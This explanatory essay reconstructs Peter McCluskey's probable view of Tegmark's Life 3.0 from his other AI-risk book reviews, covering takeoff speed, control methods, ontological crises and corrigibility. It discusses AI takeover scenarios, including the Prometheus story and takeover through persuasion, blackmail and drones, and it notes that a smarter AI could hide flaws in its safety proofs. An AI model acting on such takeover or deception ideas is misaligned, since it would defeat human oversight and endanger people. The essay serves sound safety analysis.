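# Peter McCluskey and Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

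## The reviewer, the book, and whether he reviewed it

Peter McCluskey is a stock market investor who has reviewed books about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) on his Bayesian Investor Blog for more than a decade. *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, is one of the better-known books on the subject. McCluskey does not seem to have reviewed it. In late May 2026, the Bayesian Investor Blog's archive (2026) listed no post called *Life 3.0* between June 2008 and 13 May 2026, and none with Tegmark's name in the title. Readers have to infer his view of the book's ideas from his other writing.

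### What the archive can and cannot rule out

The omission is a little surprising. The archive has posts named after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (July 2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (January 2020), Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (November 2020) and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (April 2021), all on related subjects. It also has one named after Tegmark's earlier book on physics, *Our Mathematical Universe* (April 2014). In the last four months of 2017, when *Life 3.0* was new, McCluskey posted about Moore's law and AI timelines, as well as Alzheimer's disease, seasteading and the causes of war.

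Still, a list of titles can miss a review. McCluskey usually names a review after the book, but he sometimes uses the author's name, as in "Piketty" (July 2018) and "Drexler on AI Risk" (January 2019), and he could have discussed Tegmark's book in a post about something else. He also writes for other sites. In *If Anyone Builds It* (2025), on the Bayesian Investor Blog, he said he had written the review with Goodreads in mind and would write another for LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and AI. General web searches found no review of *Life 3.0* by him on either site, but such searches miss a lot, and these did not cover Amazon.

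On 29 November 2026, McCluskey's front page, *All posts by Peter*, showed his nine newest posts. They include reviews of three AI books (*The Bitter Struggle*, *The AGI Chronicles* and *Obsolete*) but nothing on *Life 3.0*. The page did not show posts from between mid-May 2026 and the oldest of the nine. *The God Test* (2026), a Bayesian Investor Blog post from that period, reviews Robert Wright's book on AI and does not mention *Life 3.0* either.

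*Book Review: Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, posted on LessWrong, is easy to mistake for the missing review, but nothing ties it to McCluskey. It is a link post, a short notice that points to an article elsewhere, and its writer promises to go through the book's strengths and weaknesses section by section. The copy on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, lists no author. The most likely author is J. Thomas Moros, a LessWrong contributor, but that is unconfirmed. There is some reason to doubt that McCluskey wrote it, since he would most naturally link to his own blog, and the blog's archive has no such review.

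### What McCluskey asks of a book on AI risk

McCluskey describes his blog as the "ramblings of a somewhat libertarian stock market speculator". By early January 2026 he had filed 288 posts under book reviews, 103 under artificial intelligence, 114 under health and 87 under investing. He invests in AI companies and also thinks AI might kill everyone. In the autumn of 2026 he called the AI trade "still a very good bet", but he sold a small holding in Microsoft because the company, in a draft code of conduct, had rejected the idea that AI models might deserve welfare. He estimated that this attitude would raise the risk of doom by at least 5% on something like the current path. He also advises donors, and his recommendations include a foundation working on ways to verify a treaty to pause or pace AI development.

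McCluskey's reviews of AI risk books go back to at least February 2014, when he wrote about James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. The book is about the danger that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human, will cause human extinction. McCluskey (2014) thought Barrat presented the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, in slightly better order but with less rigour.

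McCluskey's main complaint was that Barrat showed too little curiosity about why people who call themselves AI experts disagree. Barrat treated critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. But in McCluskey's experience, a critic who ignores one step of Yudkowsky's argument has often considered another step, rejected it, and concluded that the ignored step would not change the answer. An author who doesn't find out which step the critic rejected will not change the critic's mind, and McCluskey expected the book to do little for anyone who already had an opinion.

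McCluskey thought Barrat's weakest claim was that an AGI might within hours become superintelligent, meaning far beyond the human level in general intelligence. People now use "fast takeoff" or "foom" for a jump from roughly human-level to overwhelmingly powerful AI within hours, days or weeks. McCluskey wrote that many people who had worked on AGI considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. Speed matters because it affects how likely the first AGI is to take over the world. McCluskey wanted some attention to the messier case in which an AGI takes years to become superhuman. He also wanted to know whether someone who sees a 1% chance of the first AGI conquering the world should worry. Barrat seemed to him interested only in readers who could be persuaded that conquest was nearly certain.

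McCluskey was equally dissatisfied with how the book handled goals. Programmers could tell an AGI to output moves that lead to checkmate under the rules of chess. That goal is easy to write down, and an AI pursuing it literally might find it useful to turn the planet into computing hardware. Programmers could instead have a human arbiter decide whether the AI has won. "Human arbiter" is hard to define in ordinary software, but software clever enough to take over the world might well be clever enough to understand the concept. McCluskey could imagine either outcome. He wanted someone to press the optimists on how the AI would handle its goal *before* it reached human-level intelligence, and Barrat did not.

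McCluskey also thought Barrat's historical analogies were thin. Barrat's examples of advanced beings meeting less advanced ones all involved Europeans arriving among Native Americans. McCluskey suggested Japan's contact with the West after centuries of isolation, humans and Neanderthals, and the ancient merger that put mitochondria inside our cells. He presumably wanted these cases included because they ended very differently from one another.

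Eleven years later he was much warmer about Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable*. His 2025 review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, also titled *Uncontrollable*, called the book "by far the best introduction to AI risk" for readers new to the subject. The book was then 14 months old. Events have discredited something in most AI books by that age, but he found no clear example in this one. He already knew nearly everything in it, but it led him to rethink some questions he had neglected, and he lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction this century from 15% to 12%. He raised his estimate of the chance of a safe but disappointing future to 10%.

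Most of McCluskey's review is complaints about flaws that, he estimates, make the book perhaps 10% less valuable than an ideal one. His main complaint is that McKee is overconfident. McKee dismisses Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (do no harm, obey orders, protect yourself, in that order of priority) as not remotely viable, but McCluskey thinks they come close enough to working that people will be tempted to use them. McKee worries that an AI forbidden to harm humans might balk at surgery because it starts with a cut. McCluskey answers that current AIs already have enough common sense to get this right. He worries instead that an AI might obey the first law too thoroughly, moving most of the world's resources from beer, skiing and fancy churches to curing cancer and depression, and that people would wait a very long time before it took their orders. He would rank obeying orders above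 avoiding harm.

McCluskey also noticed that McKee does not quite explain how an AI with the wrong goals leads to extinction. Someone who had read only this book might expect a dull, pampered existence instead. He mostly let that pass, since few upcoming decisions depend on the difference. He was more critical of the proposed remedies. McKee calls for a crash programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings, but Apollo employed rocket scientists with proven expertise, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about which approaches are promising, and McKee offers no way of deciding whom to trust. McCluskey conceded that this was, unfortunately, a fairly accurate picture of the leading safety plans. In his 2026 review of *The God Test*, he again wanted more usable advice, with at least a little detail about which AI policies to adopt.

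McCluskey mentions neither Tegmark nor *Life 3.0* in his review of McKee's book. He calls McKee's book "by far the best introduction" but does not say which others he compared it with. *Life 3.0* is also written for general readers, but that is not enough to show that he was judging it too.

### What *Life 3.0* contains

Tegmark was born in Stockholm, trained as a cosmologist, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He defines life and intelligence as a physicist would. According to sive.rs' notes on *Life 3.0*, life is a "process that can retain its complexity and replicate", and intelligence is the "ability to accomplish complex goals". Neither definition mentions cells or brains, so a machine can in principle satisfy both. Axios' *Life's third act* (2017) reports a longer definition of life as a self-replicating system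 that processes information and whose information, the "software", determines both how it behaves and how its hardware is built.

The book's title comes from a division of life into three stages, which Johnson (2026) summarises in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, depends on evolution to change both its hardware and its software. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can rewrite much of their software by learning languages, skills and ideas, but are stuck with the bodies evolution gave them. Life 3.0 could design both. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the book contains little about redesigning hardware and that its real subject is AI that rapidly redesigns its own software.

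The opening supports what he says. Tegmark begins with a 19-page story about the small Omega Team, which secretly builds an AI named Prometheus. Prometheus specializes in programming AI systems, and at first it is worse at this than people are. Within five hours it has redesigned itself four times and become superhuman at the job. After another five hours and several more redesigns, it can do half the tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, well enough to earn money. Within three days it can read and write like a human and is producing first-rate animated films, which bring in more money. Over the following months the team uses it to gain control of the news media, education, public opinion and finally the world. All of this could have happened faster, but the humans were careful to keep Prometheus under their control.

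The story rests on Tegmark's argument that the pace of AI progress may change dramatically once machines can design AI, because machines will then be improving machines, a job that humans do until that point. Humanity has always learned from accidents, as when it invented the fire extinguisher and the fire department after repeated mishaps with fire, but that works only while accidents stay small. He concludes that when a single accident could outweigh all of a technology's benefits, the safety work has to come first, as it does (more or less) with nuclear reactors. Hanson was unconvinced by the reactor example because he thought excessive precaution had arguably killed nuclear power.

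Tegmark also discusses nearer-term issues. He describes an open letter against autonomous weapons that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed, and he favours a basic income (an unconditional monthly payment to everyone) for a world where machines have taken most jobs.

The book then describes twelve long-run scenarios for humans and superintelligence. In the "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligent AI and put it to work. Tegmark doubts that several such AIs under rival owners could coexist for long, because whoever believed theirs was the strongest would be tempted to strike first. In "conquerors", AIs get rid of humanity, and in "descendants", they replace it gently while people feel proud of them, as parents do of gifted children. Tegmark considers these two scenarios remarkably similar, since they differ only in how the last generations of humans are treated.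 He also asks how the people in "descendants" could know that the machines really shared their values and were not just pretending to. Hanson replied that his own children had given him no such guarantee.

In the chapter on goals, Tegmark splits the problem of a friendly AI into getting a machine to learn human goals, adopt them, and keep them as it grows more intelligent. He is least sure of the last. People often drop their childhood goals as they grow up, and he sees hints that greater intelligence makes an agent more inclined to change its goals. He writes that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that is certain to stay friendly, or whether it can be done. He also asks whether the AI should have one group's goals or some compromise for humanity as a whole. Tegmark wants all of these questions answered before anyone develops a superintelligence.

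In the chapter on consciousness, by which he means subjective experience, Tegmark considers whether machines could feel anything. He thinks that experience depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of, so a computer might have it. This matters a good deal for the "descendants" scenario, because if the machines that inherit the universe feel nothing, nobody will be left to enjoy it. One reader, in a short review also called *Life 3.0* (2018), found that the chapter adds nothing to the work of Christof Koch, Giulio Tononi, Daniel Dennett and others whom Tegmark cites. That reader much preferred the early pages on what computation is, and complained that the book has far too many scenarios.

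## Takeoff and AI futures: his review of Superintelligence beside Life 3.0

McCluskey's review of *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was posted on the Bayesian Investor Blog on 28 July 2014 and covers much of the same ground as *Life 3.0*. Both books seriously consider a fast takeoff, within days, after which one AI, or the group controlling it, might gain lasting power over everyone else (a winner-take-all outcome). McCluskey did not believe a takeoff would happen within days, but he called *Superintelligence* substantially more thoughtful than earlier books on AGI risk, and better organized than the earlier writings he did consider thoughtful.

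### Controlling an AGI

McCluskey's favorite chapters of Superintelligence were those on getting an AGI to do what people want. Bostrom lists more methods of control than McCluskey had considered, and explains their limits clearly. The methods include tripwires (which shut a system down if it starts to behave dangerously), oracles (which only answer questions) and genies (which carry out one command and wait for the next). McCluskey also thought Bostrom did a very good job on which values to install. He summarized the answer as the best available decision theory plus an instruction to "do what I mean", but not a complete morality.

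Bostrom briefly mentions that an oracle's operator might misuse it for personal advantage. McCluskey asked why the designers of other kinds of AGI deserved less suspicion, since they could give their AGI goals that favour themselves. He also asked what people should do if they can't analyse an oracle's answer well enough to know that it is safe, and why they would do any better writing the AI themselves.

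One commenter answered that a human's safety proof contains only accidental errors, whereas a much smarter machine could hide flaws in its proof on purpose. Another, whom McCluskey addresses as Paul, was less worried, because people can limit how smart the AI is and use other AIs to check its proposals. That seems reasonable if people have time to apply the limits, which they might not in a takeoff lasting days.

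### Why he doubted a takeoff within days

McCluskey found Bostrom's treatment of takeoff speed "disappointingly philosophical". He wanted an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases went rather than on the inner logic of this one. Bostrom made little use of the plentiful, though weak, evidence about how intelligence evolved and how software improves. Yet he gave what McCluskey called a vague but "implausibly high probability" to an AI going from human-equivalent to more powerful than all of humanity in days.

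Three days later McCluskey attempted the exercise himself in *AGI Foom* (2014), a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog. He wanted to know whether past gains in intelligence and software came from a few big insights or many small ones, and whether extra effort brought diminishing returns. He used as many sets of past cases as he could, because research on political forecasting had found that people who draw on several lines of reasoning tend to do better, and because his experience in the stock market had made him wary of models whose results depend on a single number.

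He gave the most weight to evidence from data compression. A program has to find patterns in a file to compress it, and several AI researchers treat this ability as a rough proxy for intelligence. On the Calgary Corpus, a compression benchmark, results improved by 20% over the first seven years but by less than 2% over the four years between the last two entries. His second-best evidence was the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores, which had been steady enough to suggest many small insights.

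Katja Grace, a researcher who studies technological trends, had surveyed six other kinds of software, with messier results. Programs for SAT problems, a standard class of logic puzzles, needed 19% less time each year across three competitions between 2007 and 2011. Their progress was speeding up over that period, though older, poorer data showed it slowing down. Chess programs improved in erratic jumps, but no jump was large compared with fifty years of progress.

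McCluskey also considered Robin Hanson's model of history, in which growth is mostly steady but occasionally shifts to a much faster rate. If AGI causes the next shift, the model suggests a takeoff of a few years. McCluskey thought it more likely, under this model, that AGI would cause the shift after that. The takeoff would then be fast in calendar time but last more than a decade as experienced by the fastest whole brain emulations, which are detailed copies of particular human brains running on computers. He preferred to measure time as the emulations experience it because that better indicates how far a frontrunner could pull ahead.

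McCluskey still thought growth would probably speed up once, by an important amount, when software reached human level. But he expected an AGI somewhat above human ability to need a lot more improvement before it could conquer a world of humans and almost-human-level AIs. If its abilities improved unevenly, its opponents would also have more time to find a weakness.

Bostrom had suggested that, despite such evidence, a general-purpose reasoner might improve unnoticed while specialized techniques still outperformed it, and then suddenly overtake them. McCluskey thought this unlikely because general-purpose software seemed harder to speed up than special-purpose software, though he called the evidence only roughly consistent with that idea.

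An outside view can also go badly wrong if it relies on the wrong past cases, as McCluskey later pointed out in the Bayesian Investor Blog's *IABIED* (2025). Hanson had asked veterans of a conference on uncertainty in AI how far their field had come in twenty years. They said 5-10% of the way to human-level AI, so he concluded that the rest would probably take at least a century. But neural network researchers mostly went to a different conference, and they were just noticing an important acceleration. McCluskey's own evidence from 2014 has a similar weakness, since little of it came from neural networks, even though he had predicted in his 1993 master's thesis that they would become the foundation of AI.

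### One winner or many AGIs

Takeoff speed mattered so much to McCluskey because it affected who would end up in control. Rivals have no time to catch up if the leading project needs only days, but they can copy it if it needs years. He wrote that disagreement over takeoff speed was almost the only reason he and Bostrom differed on the likelihood of a winner-take-all outcome. He also suspected that people who expected a single winner even after a slow takeoff would wish Bostrom had analysed that case in more detail.

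He left more room for that case in October 2019, in a review of Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* in the Bayesian Investor Blog's *Book Reviews*. His one complaint about Chivers's account of the argument for AI risk was that it contained only vague hints about why other AIs couldn't stop one bad AI. He called the winner-take-all claim controversial and somewhat connected to foom, but added, without saying how, that it "might be correct even without foom".

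McCluskey had the impression that Bostrom doubted people could do much about worlds in which several AGIs become superhuman, and this seemed strange to him. He wanted to know whether people could influence whether the AGIs form a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the top level of the world, which may be one AI or several acting together. He also wanted to know how the AGIs would treat lesser intelligences, and how humans could bargain for "a habitable niche" among many unfriendly AGIs. Paul replied that Bostrom probably thought most of the book's problems still applied with many AGIs. Paul agreed, though he thought a singleton was not very likely.

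McCluskey was also less optimistic than Bostrom about monitoring. Bostrom thought it would not be too hard to identify the most capable people with a long-standing interest in AGI research. McCluskey's counterexample was Tim Berners-Lee, who created the World Wide Web while the leading hypertext researchers barely noticed him. The many people who wrongly believe they are making progress on AGI could make the competent ones harder to spot.

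In the Chivers review he extended this doubt to treaties that would require outside scrutiny of an AGI before anyone switches it on. He expected hundreds of attempts that looked as if they might succeed, and wouldn't have been surprised by millions of launches in which a developer had some hope of reaching human level. A developer who changes one setting a day can't wait for inspectors each time. By September 2025 he thought it was fairly easy, for the time being, to tell which chips matter for AI, which gives regulators something to monitor. But he wrote on the Bayesian Investor Blog that he still expected AI research to evade restrictions more easily than nuclear weapons work does.

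### Whole brain emulation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter on worlds dominated by emulations, and McCluskey guessed that Hanson's writings had inspired it. McCluskey did not see such a world as a real alternative to the book's other scenarios, because he thought a more cleverly designed AGI that improves itself faster would probably replace it at some point. He later noted in *AGI Timelines* (Bayesian Investor Blog, 2016) that Hanson's book on emulations relies heavily on other kinds of AGI taking a long time to arrive.

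McCluskey did not find human-like motives very reassuring either. Judging by the people who have taken over large countries, he thought a human-derived intelligence that conquered the world would be neither safe nor friendly, although its goals would be closer to his than those of a machine that fills the universe with smiley faces. Its main advantage, in his view, would be a lower risk of improving itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind, but that would also make it more likely that a different design overtakes it.

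McCluskey was suspicious that Bostrom seemed to rate the risks of emulation as comparable to those of AGI. Competition might gradually drive out human traits, but he didn't expect enough time between emulations and AGI for that to have large effects. Many humans might lack the resources to survive, which he found scary but not as bad as extinction. He also rejected Bostrom's claim that building AGI first would remove the risks of emulation. He thought it more likely than Bostrom did that several independently designed AGIs would form a weakly coordinated singleton, which could leave both problems unsolved.

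Paul thought emulations could become very different from humans, because brains tolerate a surprising amount of tampering and an experimenter could try changes on a copy, keep one that helps, and repeat the process dozens of times. McCluskey replied that the few drugs that improve productivity, such as caffeine and modafinil, hardly change a person's humanity, and that drugs with larger effects on personality tend to reduce productivity. He therefore expected improved emulations to be faster or have better input and output, but not to hold different values. Paul's point is still hard to dismiss, because the effects of one drug are weak evidence about the effects of dozens of selected changes in a row.

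### His forecasts in 2025

By 2025 McCluskey expected AI to become powerful soon, but he still disagreed with people who expected this almost immediately. *AI 2027*, a pair of detailed scenarios for the end of the decade, has AI reach superhuman coding ability in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. In *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025), on the Bayesian Investor Blog, he put the mean time from superhuman coding to superintelligence at about three years. He based this partly on Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts become the bottleneck. He expected a mildly superhuman coder around 2029.

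He also doubted that the race would have only two serious contestants, as in *AI 2027*. He gave that a 20% chance and expected three to six projects to matter. His intuition was that a project three months behind the leader would still count, but he admitted he couldn't give clear arguments either way. He asked how large a lead in nuclear weapons the United States would have needed to conquer the world in the 1940s, and how large an advantage Cortés had over the Aztecs. Three months sounds small beside such cases, but he distrusted the comparison because technological change has sped up so much. He also suspected that accumulated knowledge had mattered more than differences in intelligence in those cases.

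That autumn he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He told general readers to start from the assumption that "nothing ever happens". That rule had helped him make money in the stock market, but it had also made him complacent about COVID, and he thought AI was another exception. Based on many trend lines, he expected AI to surpass humans in the early 2030s. He wanted to prepare for a possible shutdown of AI development around 2027, and thought there was about a 30% chance that one would be politically feasible then. But he preferred to leave the decision until better AIs could advise on it and help enforce it.

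His clearest statement on takeoff is in *IABIED*, his follow-up for readers who already knew the debate, where he expected a close call. He thought an AI that gains godlike powers within days of reaching human level would almost certainly be able to conquer humanity. One that takes a decade to become clearly but not dramatically smarter than any human at every task probably would not, because by then people would have defences built with AI that is itself smarter than any one person.

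Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their argument depends on a fast takeoff. McCluskey thought takeoff speed affected nearly all of it, including whether a frightening incident would come in time to change AI policy significantly. He put the chance of that above 50%, but said he would put it at about 5% if he believed in their version of foom. He also thought an AI would have more reason to keep its promises if it had to trade with many other AIs. He expected takeoff to be fast enough that he worried they were right about AIs breaking deals, but he had trouble respecting anyone more than 80% confident that AIs would break them.

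### The Omega Team and Tegmark's scenarios

McCluskey does not seem to have applied these arguments to *Life 3.0*, so the comparison is an inference from them. In *AGI Foom*, he notes that Tegmark's earlier book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, suggests a takeoff of "hours or seconds". That is even faster than the days McCluskey found implausible in Bostrom.

The Omega Team's AI, Prometheus, fails McCluskey's outside-view test. Nothing in his 2014 data improved nearly as fast as Prometheus does in its first few hours, and he estimated that going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about three years. The story also depends on every other team being too far behind to catch up, whereas he expected several to be close.

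He would probably find the Omega Team's secrecy easier to accept, given what he wrote about Berners-Lee. In an August 2013 Bayesian Investor Blog post on the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, he wrote that a company developing AGI might not publicize the project, and that small investors can very rarely tell an AGI that will go foom from one that "merely makes some people rich". Outsiders would see the Omega Team as just a company with a run of hit films. The team takes over largely through the news media and public opinion, which is fairly close to what he expected. He thought a realistic AI takeover would look rather mundane, with persuasion, blackmail and control of drone swarms.

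Tegmark and McCluskey also agree about the consequences of takeoff speed. Tegmark writes that other companies could catch up if takeoff took decades. He calls both a fast takeoff and a single winner controversial, and spends the rest of that chapter on slower takeoffs, worlds with several powers, cyborgs and uploads (his word for emulations). The two also have similar views on uploads. Tegmark suspects there are simpler ways to build a human-level machine than the one evolution found, and McCluskey expected cleverer designs to replace emulations.

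McCluskey thought Bostrom had neglected the question of whether several superintelligences would end up as one. Tegmark takes it up in his "enslaved god" scenario, where he worries about a first strike between rival owners, and elsewhere in the book, where he asks why several superintelligences wouldn't merge or lose out to the smartest. A merger would resemble McCluskey's weakly coordinated singleton, and it would not need a fast takeoff. But McCluskey also took seriously the possibility that AIs would trade with one another, which would give them a reason not to fight.

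In Tegmark's "conquerors" and "descendants" scenarios, the machines already have all the power. McCluskey's question about a habitable niche applies to an earlier stage, when several AGIs still compete and humans might have something to offer one of them.

### Hanson's objection and a reply

Hanson criticized the book for the same reason in his Overcoming Bias post. He thought a 350-page book should argue in detail for such an unusual forecast, but he found only a few short arguments. Tegmark suspects that a design much better than the human mind is simple and easy to find. A team that found one and kept it secret could get ahead of everyone else, but Hanson pointed out that this does not make such a discovery likely. Tegmark also cites a long trend towards coordination over larger distances, but Hanson thought this hardly implied that one AI would quickly take over the world.

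Hanson's deeper objection was that Prometheus first becomes generally intelligent and then masters particular tasks with modest data and hardware, whereas people mostly learn specific skills. Students, for example, struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. He thought the closest precedent might be early humans, who acquired the general ability to talk, reason and copy one another and needed roughly a million years to take over.

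A commenter on Overcoming Bias explained Hanson's position by imagining a factory that can make anything, including copies of itself. Whoever built the first one would seem bound to take over the economy. But the commenter argued that, in practice, specialized factories that trade with one another would outcompete it, so the economy as a whole improves itself, rather than any one factory. The commenter added that if intelligence turned out to be a fairly simple process, the fears about foom would be correct. Neural networks have since given both sides some support. They are a general method, which fits Tegmark's view, but they succeeded through what *IABIED* describes as brute force, whereas Tegmark's Prometheus had no vast hardware or large datasets.

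The best reply in the comments concerns safety in a world with many AIs. Hanson had argued that if each superintelligence holds only a small share of the world's power, the rest of the world can limit the damage when one escapes control. When a commenter asked why, the answer, apparently from Hanson, was that in most of history one small part of the world could not destroy the whole. The commenter called this a huge assumption, because there are more ways to destroy a complex system, such as a human body, than to protect it. The reply was only that the assumption is common and that an author who rejects it should say so. This is a fair complaint about Tegmark's book, but it doesn't show that many AIs would be safe. The same problem affects McCluskey's hope that defences will improve fast enough.

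### What the measured pace shows

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public AI models are improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. This does not settle the dispute, because rapid progress could precede a takeoff lasting either years or days. A jump could still come once AI does nearly all of the research, which is when Tegmark expects the pace to change.

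There are signs that the change has begun. METR, the AI evaluation group that published that report, also studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop it, in contrast to what McCluskey found in data compression. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

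Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, whose timeline McCluskey had thought too fast. This recent evidence counts against McCluskey's slower forecast, but a year is still much longer than the few days in the Omega Team scenario.

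## Goals, provable safety and consciousness: his comments on Tegmark's other work

McCluskey seems to have come closest to discussing the chapter on goals in *Life 3.0* in a short comment from December 2018. It appears in the Bayesian Investor Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), his review of a collection of papers edited by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that includes one by Tegmark. Tegmark asks what would happen if programmers told an AI to maximize the number of human souls that go to heaven, and the AI then decided that souls don't exist. McCluskey thought this case unlikely, but human values seemed to him complex enough that any attempt to encode them in an AI risks a similar result.

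### Souls and diamonds

Researchers call this problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things it believes exist. The crisis occurs when the agent improves its ontology and its goal refers to something no longer in it. The paper that introduced the idea, which McCluskey quotes in *Ontological Crises* (2018) on the Bayesian Investor Blog, adds that the agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan.

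In Tegmark's example, the AI's goal of sending as many souls as possible to heaven works at first. The AI believes in people, souls and a heaven, so it can compare plans by estimating how many souls each would send there. Then it learns more about brains, and nothing in its new picture of human beings matches the word "soul". Its goal hasn't changed, but every plan now scores zero, so the goal no longer helps it choose between them. To act, it needs a substitute. It could count the people who die believing in heaven, or those who follow the religion's rules, or it could try to work out what its programmers were hoping for. These substitutes would lead to very different worlds, and the original goal provides no basis for choosing among them.

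Nate Soares gives a milder example in the same collection. Programmers tell an AI to make diamond, which they define in terms of carbon atoms. The AI then switches to a nuclear model of matter, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The programmers need to know that it will still identify some of those particles as carbon. There is a right answer in this case, because a carbon atom is one with six protons in its nucleus, and the AI only has to find that pattern in its new model. Most human values are probably somewhere between diamonds and souls. "Harm" surely refers to something, but a much better theory of the mind might divide it into several things that people have never had to tell apart.

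### A crisis he could not resolve

McCluskey complained later that month that writers usually pick examples where it is moderately obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis. He constructed an example where he didn't know what he would want.

His imaginary AI holds a crude version of the person-affecting view, on which only people who exist now matter morally. He notes that the view's more sophisticated defenders do count future people. The AI's programmer thinks in Newtonian terms, with a single "now" for the whole universe. The programmer then dies, and the AI lets nobody else change its ethics. Much later, when people from Earth have begun to colonize other galaxies, the AI has to decide which of them exist now.

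Relativity has no universal present. Two observers moving relative to each other at speed *v* disagree by roughly *vd/c²* about which moment is "now" at a distance *d*, where *c* is the speed of light. The disagreement is negligible on Earth, but for a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, the Earth's rotation alone can shift the present by up to about four years in one direction and then, half a day later, in the other. McCluskey pointed out that distant people could move in and out of moral relevance as the Earth turns. Copies of the AI with significantly different velocities could disagree by centuries about when someone starts to count, even if they agreed on all the facts.

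McCluskey's first guess was that the AI would use its own frame of reference, since that is closest to what the programmer had in mind. It could instead adopt a standard frame, like a standard time zone, but he found that arbitrary and wasn't sure that any frame avoids weird results. It could also count only people born early enough for light from their births to have reached it, but he doubted that this captured why anyone holds the person-affecting view.

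The AI could also give up the view, either because it decides that some other morality is objectively correct or because it guesses what the programmer would have chosen instead. McCluskey would have preferred the guess if the programmer would have abandoned the view, but he stipulated that the programmer had good reasons to keep it. Both possibilities involved an "unsettling lack of control over the AI's ethics", and he was unsure whether people should try to prevent them. All the options seemed somewhat counterintuitive to him, but he did not claim that any was wrong.

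### Whether an AI would keep its goals

Tegmark doubts that an AI would keep its goals, partly because children outgrow theirs. McCluskey had already warned about this sort of comparison in his 2014 review of *Superintelligence* on the Bayesian Investor Blog. In the book, Bostrom uses the term "final goal", a goal an agent pursues for its own sake, without explaining it carefully. McCluskey expected readers who think of AIs as people to imagine something like a human goal, which the AI might want to modify if it conflicted with other goals.

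By contrast, an AI with a final goal in Bostrom's sense uses that goal to judge every proposal, including any proposal to change it, so an AI that wants souls in heaven will normally see no benefit in wanting something else. This doesn't protect the goal in an ontological crisis, because the AI never chooses to give it up.

That may be why McCluskey treated the two dangers differently. In the Yampolskiy review he was "not too concerned" about an AI's values drifting over time. He thought that if people get the AI to handle its values approximately right at the start, it will use its growing wisdom to make later changes more safely. He did see some risk from ontological crises. He was apparently more confident than Tegmark that an AI's goals would last, but he took the problem in Tegmark's example seriously.

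He also doubted that a powerful AI needs goals of this kind at all. He thought the most important paper in the collection was probably the one by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, though he found it "frustratingly cryptic". Many writers assume that a powerful AI will have goals about distant places and the far future. Google Translate's goal covers only the next sentence it will produce, and normal engineering doesn't push it to look much further ahead. Drexler suggests that people could build a superintelligent system from fairly specialized parts like this. Such a system would presumably be less exposed to an ontological crisis, since its goal concerns its immediate output rather than the contents of the universe.

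McCluskey thought Drexler's approach was worth trying even if it had only a 50% chance of producing human-level AI, because it carried little risk. He thought persuading AI researchers to stick to it would take "slightly less than heroic effort", perhaps a bit more than it has taken to avoid nuclear war or contain Ebola. He expected trouble from products such as Alexa and Siri, whose makers have some incentive to let the system learn about its user in ways that blur the line. He regarded the approach as temporary and expected people to use these systems to help develop a more permanent solution.

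### Corrigibility as the only goal

McCluskey has since settled on a different answer, which is to give the AI no human values to preserve. His 2024 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal*, adapts a proposal by the AI safety researcher Max Harms. A corrigible AI lets its overseers correct, redirect or shut it down. In Harms's version, the AI regards itself as a flawed tool and concentrates on helping its principal (the person or group it answers to) fix the AI's mistakes. It tries to find out what the principal wants, keeps records of its reasoning, and warns of problems the principal would want to notice. It also keeps its ambitions local. For example, if a user would prefer that people abroad didn't die of malaria, the AI should be cautious about concluding that the user wants it to act on that preference.

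Harms also tried to express corrigibility as an equation, multiplying the principal's empowerment by low impact on the world, but he judged the result close but still wrong. McCluskey expects developers to train an AI on examples of the concept instead. He thinks corrigibility is a simpler concept than "democracy" or "human values", but he worries that people who try to describe it keep coming up with different descriptions.

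McCluskey argues against training in other values because people don't know which of their values they will want to keep. Many are rules of thumb that worked in the past. Taboos on promiscuous sex, for example, arose partly to deter sexually transmitted diseases. An AI company might train a model to avoid depicting violence, and a more capable successor might come to care about depictions of violence over the whole future and resist any attempt to change that. McCluskey would want it changed, because he wants AIs to accurately depict any violence that a company inflicts on animals. His best guess was that current training on human feedback tends to lock in such mistakes, but he doubted that even experts clearly understood how strongly.

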